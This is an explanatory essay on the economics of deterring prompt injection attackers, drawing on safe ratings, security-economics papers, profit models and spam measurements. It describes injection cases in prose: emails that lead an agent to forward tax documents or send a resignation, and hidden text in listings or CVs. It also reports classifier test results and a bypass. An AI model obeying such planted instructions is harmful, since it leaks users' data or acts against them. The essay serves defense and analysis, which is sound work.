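# Raising attacker cost as a security goal, and which prompt injection attackers it deters

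## Making attacks unprofitable, and what prompt injection is

In security engineering, the goal of raising attacker cost is to make a defense cost more to beat than an attacker stands to gain, even if someone with enough time or money could still get through. Engineers have applied this reasoning to safes, passwords and software for decades. More recently, AI companies have applied it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of its user's wishes. Nobody has a complete cure for prompt injection, so the safety of AI systems that read email and browse the web depends partly on which attackers a higher cost would deter.

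### Safes, passwords and bugs

A burglar with enough time can open any safe. Matt Blaze's *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) explains that safes differ in how long they should take to open, what resources that requires and what evidence it leaves. The best ratings from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organization, are for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes. *Security Principles*, a chapter of the textbook for Berkeley's computer security course, CS 161, puts the price of a safe that resists common tools at about $3,000 for 15 minutes and $5,000 for 30 minutes. One that resists common tools, a cutting torch and four ounces of explosives for an hour costs upwards of $50,000. According to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, a gun safe earns the lowest of three grades by resisting one technician with hand tools for five minutes. Buyers choose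 a rating to suit the contents, since, as the Berkeley textbook says, nobody should put a $100 lock on a $1 item.

A one-hour rating can mean more than an hour of protection in the field, because the testers work in a laboratory with good equipment and no fear of arrest. Blaze notes that a US government container rated at zero minutes against force may take an hour or more to open in the field, and the work attracts considerable attention. The rating also leaves out the burglar's risk of getting caught.

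The rating can also overstate a safe's security. Testers use the tools they know, so a better drill may cut the time. A burglar may also not need to drill, because most commercial safes have a lock that a practiced person can open by interpreting faint feedback from the dial, without elaborate equipment and without leaving a trace. The thickness of the steel hardly matters against that person. Most of the effort goes into learning the technique, which the burglar has to do only once.

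In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers under the name *work factor*. They proposed comparing the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. A four-letter password, for example, has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible combinations. Someone typing guesses at a terminal would need weeks to try them all, while a machine that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second, so the password is adequate only against the first attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle applied only imperfectly to computers, however, because an attacker usually defeats a complex system by finding a mistake in it, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

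Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), put illustrative numbers on that search. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the army's computers, has the equivalent of 10 million hours a year. Paddy can expect to find one bug in the first year (a million bugs times 1,000 hours, divided by a billion). Brian finds about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1 percent. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which are ten times what his own rates yield, and the smaller figures make his case stronger. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy but barely slows him down, because he has to find whichever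 bug Paddy happens to find.

Anderson saw some ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, Paddy has to recruit a hundred helpers or exchange secrets with other subversives, which raises his costs but doesn't stop him. Engineers do better when a single fix removes a whole family of bugs, or when they make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely.

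His larger argument was that poor incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical failings do. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash machine had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. Defenders who do not bear the losses from an attack have little reason to make it expensive for the attacker.

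### How a prompt injection works

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by opening web pages, reading a mailbox or sending a message. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's web browser and its built-in agent, gives an example. A user asks the agent to go through unread email and summarize the main points. One of the emails, sent by an attacker, contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to read the instructions to summarize the email, and if it also follows them, it sends the documents to that address. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the user's computer.

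In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, whereas in *direct prompt injection* the person using the AI system types the attack. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's security team makes the same distinction. Indirect injection is the more serious worry for agents because it usually harms someone other than the attacker. It can arrive in an attachment, a calendar invitation, a shared document, a forum post or any web page, and it can make the agent do anything the agent has permission to do.

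In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, and warns against treating them alike. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats that text as a command. In Anderson's terms, this one fix removes the whole family of bugs.

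A language model has no equivalent. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email into a single prompt. The model processes that prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the email as data and train the model to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the email. Both measures help, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the email, because the labels are more tokens in the same sequence and the training only changes what the model will probably do with them.

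David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. To limit what the deputy can do, he endorses a rule from an online discussion: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading mail from strangers could not then forward files. The rule is sound, but it removes much of what people want from an agent that handles their mail.

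### A guarantee and a low success rate

A parameterised query gives a guarantee that holds for every possible input. Training and filtering lower the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets on which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. A small rate is easy to mistake for a guarantee. If an attack works on 1 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who sends the same email to a million agents can expect 10,000 successes. CS 161 teaches students to assume that if an attack works one time in a million, the attacker will try it a million times.

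Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who sees how a defense reacts can revise the attack, making it an *adaptive attack*, so later attempts improve on earlier ones. The success rate a company measured on known attacks may therefore be a poor guide to attacks designed against its latest defense. But failed attempts can also help the defender. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an injection before it works, and the failures may reveal the attempt. A low success rate means an attacker needs more attempts for each success, which is a burden only to the extent that each attempt takes labor or money or risks discovery.

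Ordinary code around the model can still give narrower guarantees. For instance, it can refuse to send any email until the user clicks a button. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, classes such confirmations as deterministic defenses, along with sanitizing URLs and restricting how an agent may chain its tools, to distinguish them from defenses that rely on machine learning. These defenses are weaker than the name suggests. They include quick pattern-matching rules that block a particular attack, and David C warns against relying on that approach because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Confirmation buttons protect only users who read before clicking.

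### The cost argument at AI companies

Without a general guarantee, the companies have tried to raise the cost of attacks. In June 2025 Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* described layers of defense for its Gemini models that were "elevating the difficulty, expense, and complexity faced by an attacker" and so pushing attackers toward methods that are easier to spot or demand more resources. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, made a similar argument in a white paper quoted by SecurityWeek. They found that a model trained against attacks blocked more of them when the prompt also warned it not to reveal private information, and that the combination worked better than either defense alone. They measured that improvement, and they believed that combining such defenses would also increase the "complexity, cost, and sophistication required for an attacker to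 succeed."

OpenAI stated the aim most directly in its December 2025 post on the Atlas browser, saying it would "continuously raise the cost of exploitation", chiefly by using an automated attacker to find new injections before outsiders do and then training the agent to resist them. It also conceded that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish wrote much the same about Google's products four months later. David C agrees that a complete fix may never come, and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, when websites adopted the technology first and their builders learned to secure it through a decade of break-ins.

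OpenAI did not quantify the cost it hoped to impose on attackers or say which ones it expected to give up. Its comparison with scams is not entirely reassuring, since scams have survived decades of countermeasures. The company also reasonably asked users to keep the agent logged out of sites where it doesn't need an account, give it narrow tasks, and check each confirmation request carefully. The company controls the rest of the defense, but the tax documents that an injection might steal belong to the user. Anderson expected trouble wherever the people who can protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

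### Who the attackers are

A cost that deters a spammer may not deter an intelligence agency. Most attackers fall into six classes, based on what they want and how they choose their victims.

| Class | What a success brings | Choice of victim |
|---|---|---|
| Mass profit-seekers | Money, often a little from each victim | Anyone the attack reaches |
| Marketers | Better treatment for a product, a website or a person | Anyone whose AI system reads their content |
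| Pranksters | Amusement or notoriety | Whoever comes along |
| Targeted criminals | Money, from a victim worth the effort | A particular person or organization |
| States | Intelligence, sabotage or influence | People and bodies of political or military interest |
| Ideological attackers | Harm to an opponent, or attention for a cause | Those who stand for what the attacker opposes |

"Marketer" is a broad label here. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a landlord who hides text in an apartment listing so that an AI assistant recommends it whatever the user asked for. The label also covers David C's example of a job candidate who hides an order in a CV to approve the application. Both could do this without thinking of it as a crime.

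Pranksters may not want anything they could sell. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. A thief gains nothing from that, but a prankster might enjoy it, and the Berkeley textbook lists teenagers out for laughs among the people a defender should consider.

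Anderson's paper describes attackers at the other end of the scale. Paddy is an ideological attacker with little money but a lot of patience, and the value he places on the list of informers can't be measured by a market price. For a state attacker, Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a flaw in Windows. Reporting the flaw would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese and get the credit for every successful operation.

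The wording of an injection seldom shows which class of attacker wrote it. A mass profit-seeker could send the email that asks for tax documents to a million inboxes, while a targeted criminal or a foreign government could send the same email to one accountant after researching the accountant's clients for a month.

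## Economic models of when a higher cost stops an attacker

An attack is worth making when the attacker expects to gain more from it than it costs. For someone who tries one attack on many targets, the condition is:

N·p·V > F + N·c + qL

The left side is the expected gain. N is the *reach*, the number of targets the attacker tries. The *success probability*, p, is the chance that the attack works on any one target, and the *payoff*, V, is what one success is worth to the attacker. On the right, F is the *search cost*, the one-time cost of finding an injection that works, and c is the *marginal cost* of aiming it at one more target. The last term, qL, is the *expected penalty*, which is the probability q of getting caught and punished times the cost L of the punishment. When OpenAI promises to raise the cost of exploitation, it is mostly promising to raise F, though training and filters also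 lower p.

### A mass attack and a single rich target

In an invented example, an attacker spends $10,000 finding an injection that works on email agents, each email costs one cent to send, and each success brings in $50. If the injection works on 1 percent of agents, and leaving out the penalty for now, each email earns an average of 49 cents after the sending cost, so the attacker recovers the $10,000 after about 20,400 emails.

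| Success probability | Average net gain per email | Emails needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.99 | about 2,000 |
| 1% | $0.49 | about 20,400 |
| 0.1% | $0.04 | 250,000 |
| 0.02% | nothing | no number is enough |

Cutting p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies the required reach by more than twelve, because the expected income per email falls tenfold while the cost of sending it stays at one cent. At 0.02 percent, which is c divided by V, the income only just covers the cost of sending. Below that point the attack loses money at any scale, even if the injection itself was free. Raising F never has this effect, because the attacker can recover the extra cost by finding more targets, and there are many email accounts. However, sending email costs so little that the cutoff for p is very low, and spammers have survived on lower response rates.

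A penalty has the same effect as raising F. A 1 percent chance of a punishment that costs the attacker $100,000 adds $1,000 to the attacker's expected cost and, at p = 1 percent, raises the break-even point from about 20,400 emails to 22,400.

Now suppose the attacker wants one company's merger plans, worth $5 million to them, and the same injection has a 1 percent chance of working. The expected gain is $50,000 and the cost is still about $10,000, so the search cost deters only attackers who can't afford to lose $10,000. The defender would have to raise F above $50,000 or push p below 0.2 percent. Even that may not be enough if the attacker can try again. At p = 0.1 percent, a single attempt has an expected gain of $5,000, less than the $10,000 cost. But the attacker pays the search cost only once, and ten independent attempts raise the expected gain to nearly $50,000.

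### Cost to break, and what reuse does to it

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a product's security by its *cost to break*, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. He suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, assuming in a footnote that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That assumption is false for any widely used product, and many AI deployments share a single model.

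The blog Chosen Plaintext (2015) describes a case in which attacking one target costs $1 million and adding a second costs another $10,000. An attacker who has already paid for the first target will go on to attack a second with $100,000 to lose, because adding it costs only $10,000, even though the average cost is $505,000 per target. The owner of a modest target therefore needs to know the marginal cost, but the cost to break mostly reflects the fixed cost, F.

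Schechter also proposed measuring the cost to break by offering rewards. If somebody sells you a working exploit for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought it at that price. If you pay a fixed reward for every new flaw, fix each one, and continue until the reports stop, you can claim that the cost is at least the reward. This lower bound depends on everyone who can find a flaw preferring the reward to any other use of the flaw. Anderson's intelligence chief would rather use a flaw to spy than report it, so this method would miss that kind of attacker.

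*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, a later paper by Schechter and Michael Smith, models thieves who find an unreported flaw in a common product and reuse it to rob one organization after another. Schechter and Smith took the penalty term from the economist Gary Becker, who in a 1968 paper on crime and punishment valued a crime as its gain minus the punishment weighted by the chance of conviction. By this formula, a 10 percent chance of losing $10,000 deters someone indifferent to risk as much as a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000. If the chance of conviction is zero, the severity of the punishment makes no difference.

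Schechter and Smith's thief has to stop once defenders find and patch the flaw the thief is using. If each theft has a probability d of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth (pV − qL)/d to the thief, where qL is now the expected penalty per theft. Suppose a theft brings $5,000 on average and carries an expected penalty of $1,000. With a 10 percent chance of exposure each time, the flaw is worth $40,000. With a 20 percent chance it is worth $20,000, so a thief who would have to spend $30,000 to find it has no financial reason to look for it, even though no single theft has become harder. For prompt injection, this is a good argument for the logging that David C recommends, provided the company can turn a logged injection into a repair that also stops reworded versions.

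A thief can avoid this by automating the attack and hitting every target before a patch arrives. Schechter and Smith assume that each extra target then adds a small risk r of losing the entire haul, for example because an alarm leads to an arrest. If every target holds the same amount, the thief's expected haul is largest at about 1/(2r) targets. At r = 0.1 percent, that is 500 targets, with a 50 percent chance of losing everything. If each target holds $50, the expected haul is $12,500, enough to justify a $10,000 search. Doubling the risk per target lowers the largest expected haul to $6,250, which is less than the search costs.

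However, r stays high only if targets defend themselves in different ways. Schechter and Smith warned that when everyone uses the same packaged defense, an attacker who has got past it once runs little extra risk by attacking the next customer. A company that protects millions of agents with one model and one filter has this problem.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most people neglect basic precautions online, yet most come to no harm in a given year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained this in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) by separating *scalable attacks*, whose cost barely grows with the number of targets, from *targeted attacks*, which take effort on each victim. Sending 10 million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending 5 million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on his talk. An attacker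 who researches each victim reaches far fewer people, so each victim has to be worth much more. Targeted attackers therefore need wealth to be concentrated in few hands and visible from outside, and they ignore nearly everyone.

Those few people are hard to find. In his later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking by hand, and an attacker must succeed once in every 20 attempts to make a profit, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. By comparison, the figures he cites for screening mammograms make them only about 14 times as likely to flag a woman with cancer as a woman without it. Attackers who can't tell good targets from bad waste most of their effort and miss most of the good ones.

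An attacker who gets in may also fail to make money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password still has to recruit a "mule" to pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers, or 10 to 18 cents each. If the $50 in the example above were 15 cents, an email that works 1 percent of the time would earn 0.15 cents on average and cost one cent, so the attack would lose money even without any defense.

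*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) concludes that a mass attack has to make money on average across everyone it reaches. For example, a dog's name might well open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Nobody does this, even though some of the victims would be profitable.

This is the best argument for raising attacker cost as a goal, but AI agents weaken it in one respect. Schechter and Smith noted that an automated thief has to recognize what is worth stealing without human help and can't tailor the theft to the victim. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can recognize valuable data and tailor the theft. For example, it can use the victim's own access to search the mailbox for tax documents and pick out the valuable ones. An attack that costs a cent per target could then steal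 data that a person previously had to find.

### A race between attacker and defender

The models above take the defense as given. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) models the choices of both the defender and the attacker. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. Here the defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws.

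The two race for the same flaw. The attacker finds it at a rate r·a, where a is effort and r is how productive the effort is, and the defender finds it at a rate m. Both waiting times are random, and the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m). If the defender wins, the opportunity is gone. If the attacker wins, the flaw brings in v per unit of time until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average. The attacker pays k per unit of effort in advance, so the expected profit is:

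(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − k·a

Each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before, so if the very first bit of effort doesn't pay, none does. For a tiny effort the gain is close to a·vr/(mμ) and the cost is k·a. The attacker therefore stays out when:

m·μ ≥ vr/k

The defender can reach this threshold by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both. Because the two rates multiply, doubling both has the same effect as quadrupling one. The threshold rises with the value of the target and falls with the cost of searching.

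The defender spends the least on deterrence by meeting the threshold exactly. When it is worth improving both the discovery and repair rates, the defender should choose them so that the price of a unit of discovery times m equals the price of a unit of repair times μ. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, deterrence costs 2.58 units when the defender can improve both rates and 3.40 when it can improve only discovery.

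Full deterrence may still not be the defender's best choice. In another example, a unit of discovery costs 1.5, a unit of repair costs 2, and a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. By the paper's formulas, a defender who buys nothing expects to lose 4, while full deterrence costs about 3.43. A rational defender would instead invest modestly, mostly in faster repair. The attacker would still get in a third of the time, but the defender's total cost, including losses, would be about 3.03.

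Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers to illustrate the model and did not fit them to real attacks. The defender has to know v, r and k, which no company knows about its attackers. The model also assumes that a break-in pays by the hour. That suits a hijacked server, but an injection that forwards tax documents pays all at once. If the attacker receives a lump sum V for winning the race, the same derivation gives m ≥ Vr/k, which does not depend on repair speed. Fast repair would then protect the next victim but would not deter an attack on the first.

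The paper also shows that testing and repair eventually cover any fixed, finite set of attacks if every open flaw keeps some minimum chance of discovery, every repair works, and no later update undoes an earlier repair. All of these assumptions are doubtful for language models, especially the last, because retraining can weaken protections that worked before. The number of tests needed also depends on how many attacks each repair stops. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each test tries one at random. Repairing them one by one takes about 7,500 tests on average. If they fall into ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29. In this example, following Anderson's advice to look for fixes that remove families of bugs reduces the number of tests by a factor of more than 250.

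### Where a higher cost fails to deter

Herley's account applies to attackers who want money. If the gain is unlimited, he wrote, the profit condition no longer constrains anyone, and the defender must again block every attack. Paddy's gain from the list of informers isn't literally unlimited, but the British Army can't look up its value and set the cost above it. Schechter and Smith made a similar point about terrorists, who benefit from the damage itself and probably feel they have less to lose if caught. A business competitor can also gain from the victim's loss without stealing anything. The profit condition still formally applies to these attackers, but the defender can't estimate V and so can't tell how high the cost needs to be.

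A cost can also stop an attacker who can't pay it, however much they want the prize. This works against a student or a small gang, but not against an intelligence agency, which may already employ the people who do the searching. The agency pays their salaries whether or not it attacks a given target, so F is close to zero for any particular operation, and the agency only has to weigh c and the chance of exposure.

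An attacker deterred by a higher cost may go elsewhere. Suppose a criminal has time for one job and would net $40,000 from company A or $20,000 from company B. If A's new defenses cut the profit to $5,000, the criminal robs B, even though robbing A would still have been profitable. A's managers see the attacks stop and conclude that their defense works, but the total number of crimes hasn't changed. Schechter and Smith treated this *displacement* as a goal for an organization. Being the last target on a thief's list is valuable because the spree may end before the thief gets there. Displacement is a sensible aim for one company, but it doesn't help companies as a group, and it fails against an attacker who wants something only A has.

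Finally, the cost may fall after the product ships. Once somebody publishes a working injection, other attackers can copy it instead of searching for their own. In the example at p = 0.1 percent, a fall in F from $10,000 to $100 moves the break-even point from 250,000 targets to 2,500, so an application with 5,000 users becomes profitable to attack. *Failure got cheap*, a post by the blogger lucavauda, describes a May 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that makes this argument about software generally. In the paper's simple model, an exploit is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. As language models reduce that cost, thousands of niche programs that attackers used to ignore become worth attacking.

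### Claims about cost that nobody can test

When a company says it has made attacks more expensive, it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove it wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that much security advice has this defect. One successful attack refutes the claim that a defense is sufficient, but nothing refutes the claim that it is necessary, because a system that has survived without it might still be breached later. For example, Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't show that a longer one is unnecessary. Defenders therefore keep adding measures and have no grounds for dropping any.

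The more modest claim that a measure improves security is often no easier to test. If people with the measure fare no better than people without it, its supporters can reply that it is a second line of defense, which makes no difference until the first one fails. They can also reply that attackers haven't exploited this weakness yet, or that the attack is so rare that a difference would take millions of users and several years to show up. Any of these may be true, but someone who accepts them all in advance is no longer making a claim about outcomes.

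Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. A company could claim, for example, that a skilled person with $10,000 and one month will not find a prompt injection that works on more than 1 percent of its agents. Anyone could try to disprove that claim, and Schechter's rewards would give them a reason to.

### The dispute over filters that stop 99 percent of attacks

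Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has long argued that a high blocking rate is the wrong goal. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) noted that vendors advertise filters that catch 95 percent of attacks, but wrote that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". He advises users never to combine three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, an attacker can't use the agent to steal the data, however persuasive the injection is.

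In December 2025 guidance for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C also expects no complete fix for prompt injection, but treats it as a risk to reduce and contain, or to avoid where a system can't tolerate it. On this view, a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks is useful, but nobody should rely on it alone.

The profit condition can settle part of this. Willison's grade is too harsh for a spammer but right for an attacker who wants one valuable secret and can keep trying. Suppose the injection in the earlier example works on 10 percent of agents without a filter. A filter that stops 95 percent of the successes raises the break-even point from about 2,000 emails to about 42,000, and one that stops 99 percent raises it to 250,000. That could make the attack unprofitable for a spammer with a limited list of addresses. Now suppose an attacker wants the $5 million merger plans and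 each attempt takes $100 of labor. If attempts are independent, the expected cost per success is $2,000 when the filter lets through 5 percent and $10,000 when it lets through 1 percent, and both are trivial next to $5 million.

Assuming that attempts are independent also favours the defender, since an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. Willison's comparison with web security is inexact too. Stopping 95 percent of attacks isn't good enough there partly because programmers can stop all SQL injection with parameterised queries, and language models have no equivalent. Willison says developers can get close to full protection by designing the agent differently, and he describes several designs from a 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. In one, the agent fixes its list of actions before reading anything from outside. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss,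 it commits to that recipient before opening the calendar. A malicious calendar entry can then corrupt the text of the message but can't redirect it to a stranger. The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads.

Better models have since narrowed the disagreement. Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog in June that the labs' training does seem to make these attacks much harder. In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether each action is safe. Anthropic reported that only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused the one clearly dangerous command each was shown, and that auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against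 three Anthropic models running in auto mode.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is much better than 99 percent, but it would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent if the attempts were independent. They weren't, because they came from only 72 scenarios, so the true rate could be higher. Later the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. It relied on a malicious download, and Willison accepted a reader's correction that this was not strictly a prompt injection, since the model never obeyed any planted instructions. The distinction would matter little to a victim. The attack bypassed the part that Anthropic had measured, much as Blaze's safecracker works on the lock instead of the steel.

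Willison now advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, which is very close to David C's conclusion. They differ in emphasis, but both base the decision to deploy on what happens after an injection gets through.

### When an imperfect defense is rational

The defender has a condition too. Let B be the yearly benefit of using the agent, D the yearly cost of defending it, A the number of attempts against it and H the harm from each success. Deploying the agent is worthwhile when:

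B > D + A·p·H

The condition requires a limit on H but does not require p to be zero. *The Iterated Weakest Link*, an article on the economics of security investment, likewise raises the possibility that letting some attacks succeed is rational when the alternative is to over-invest in defense.

Suppose an agent answers a shop's email and can issue refunds of up to $50. If it receives 10,000 injections a year and 0.1 percent of them work, the shop loses at most $500 a year, a minor expense. If the same agent, with the same filter, could make payments of up to $1 million, the possible loss would be $10 million a year. Reducing that to $500 through filtering alone would require a success rate of one in 20 million, which no one could verify without many millions of tests. Capping payments is much easier, and ordinary code can enforce the cap. A cap also limits the attacker's payoff, so fewer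 people will try.

An average loss can hide the risk that many attacks succeed at once. If one injection works on the shop's agent every time, an attacker can send it 10,000 times, and the $50 cap on each refund allows a loss of $500,000. The shop also needs a limit on the total, such as requiring a person to approve any refunds after the first 20 each day, which holds the loss to $1,000 a day until somebody notices. A company whose model runs in millions of agents has to consider its total exposure too, and it can't assume that attacks on different customers succeed or fail independently.

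The cap on refunds works because the attacker gains what the shop loses. With stolen information, the gain and the loss can be very different. A set of tax documents might sell for a few dollars, but the theft could cause their owner months of trouble. A low resale value may keep mass profit-seekers away, but it doesn't limit H. The defender has to limit what the agent can reach, or be sure that someone can undo what it does.

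Any such calculation also goes out of date. A deployment that made sense when a working injection took a month to find may not make sense once it takes an afternoon, so anyone relying on the search cost has to keep measuring it. They also have to count everyone's losses, because a company that collects B while its users suffer H will find the agent worth deploying whenever B exceeds D, whatever the success rate is.

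## Measured evidence from spam and proof-of-work

Whether an attack is profitable depends on figures that attackers keep secret, but researchers have measured several of them for email spam. Spam is a useful comparison for prompt injection because sending one more message, like planting one more injection, costs almost nothing. Defenders have also tried for decades to make spam unprofitable, by proposing a charge for each message and by cutting off spammers' income.

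### What 350 million emails earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control). Storm's "worker" machines sent the spam, a few master servers sent them instructions, and "proxy" machines relayed messages between the two. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies because outsiders could reach them over the internet. When a worker collected its instructions through one of these proxies, the researchers' software replaced the links in the spam with links to copies of the spammers' websites. The workers would have sent the emails anyway, and the copies took no card numbers and installed nothing harmful.

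One copy imitated an online pharmacy. Visitors who tried to check out got an error page, and the researchers counted each as a sale. Over 26 days the workers tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 83 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, almost always a male-enhancement product. That is one sale per 12.4 million attempted emails, and the sales would have brought in $2,731.88 in total.

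In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox and Hotmail let in none. The campaign continued anyway, partly because many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filter. The researchers handled only about 1.5 percent of Storm's traffic, from which they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in around $9,500 on each active day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran every day.

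The campaign's margin was very thin. It earned $7.86 per million emails, and the pharmacy probably kept half, leaving $3.93 for the spammer. The going rate for sending spam was just under $80 per million, so anyone who hired a botnet at that price would have spent nearly $28,000 to earn less than $1,400. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves, and that their main cost was paying two or three good programmers.

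They also suggested that spammers with such thin margins might be vulnerable to new defenses. That is clearly true of anyone renting a botnet. It is less clear for the botnet's owner, who pays programmers the same amount however many emails go out and could perhaps afford another programmer to get around a new filter. A cost on every email would be much harder to absorb. A thousandth of a cent per email comes to $10 per million emails, which is more than the campaign earned per million.

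These figures are rough because they rest on only 28 sales. Chance alone could have produced that number if the true average were anywhere from about 19 to 40, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their rate to other campaigns. Storm's own campaigns differed widely. About 124 million emails tricked 541 people into running a program disguised as greeting-card software, a success rate 54 times that of the pharmacy emails. But at the 10 to 18 cents per hijacked computer that Herley cites, those victims' computers would have sold for less than $100 in total, so this campaign would have earned far less per email than the pharmacy one.

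### Charging for every email

In 1992, before Storm, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email, a method now known as *proof-of-work*. In Adam Back's version, hashcash, the computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs the result through a scrambling function. It keeps changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Finding such a number takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it by running the function once.

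Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long the puzzle would have to take. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs about $1 a day including electricity and an internet connection, and they allowed another $1 a day for the spammer's pay. Spammers were charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, but Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to its earlier level of 0.1 cents. At that price, a spammer has to send 2,000 emails a day to cover the $2. The puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds to limit each machine to that number.

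Spammers would buy fast computers, and even the fairest puzzles then available ran four times faster on some machines than on others. A puzzle that limited spammers to 2,000 emails a day would therefore limit someone with a slow computer to about 500. That is only about eight times the 60 or so legitimate emails the average computer sent each day, not counting mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would use hijacked machines. The owner pays for the computer and the electricity, and may never notice a program solving puzzles at low priority. The puzzle costs the spammer no money and can only limit how many emails each machine sends. To cut spam to 1 percent of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each of a million hijacked machines to 250 emails a day, which means it would have to take 346 seconds to solve. That limit would be only about four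 times what the average honest machine sent.

Many honest customers send far more email than average. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56 percent sent more than four times the average and 0.62 percent sent more than eight times. The problem is worse when measured by the hour, because a hijacked machine can work all night, while many people turn on their computers just before sending mail. By that measure, the stricter limit would have hindered 13 percent of customers and the looser one 5 percent. Laurie and Clayton had already assumed that mailing lists would be exempt. Spammers could use hijacked computers, but a business that emailed each customer separately would have to buy more of its own.

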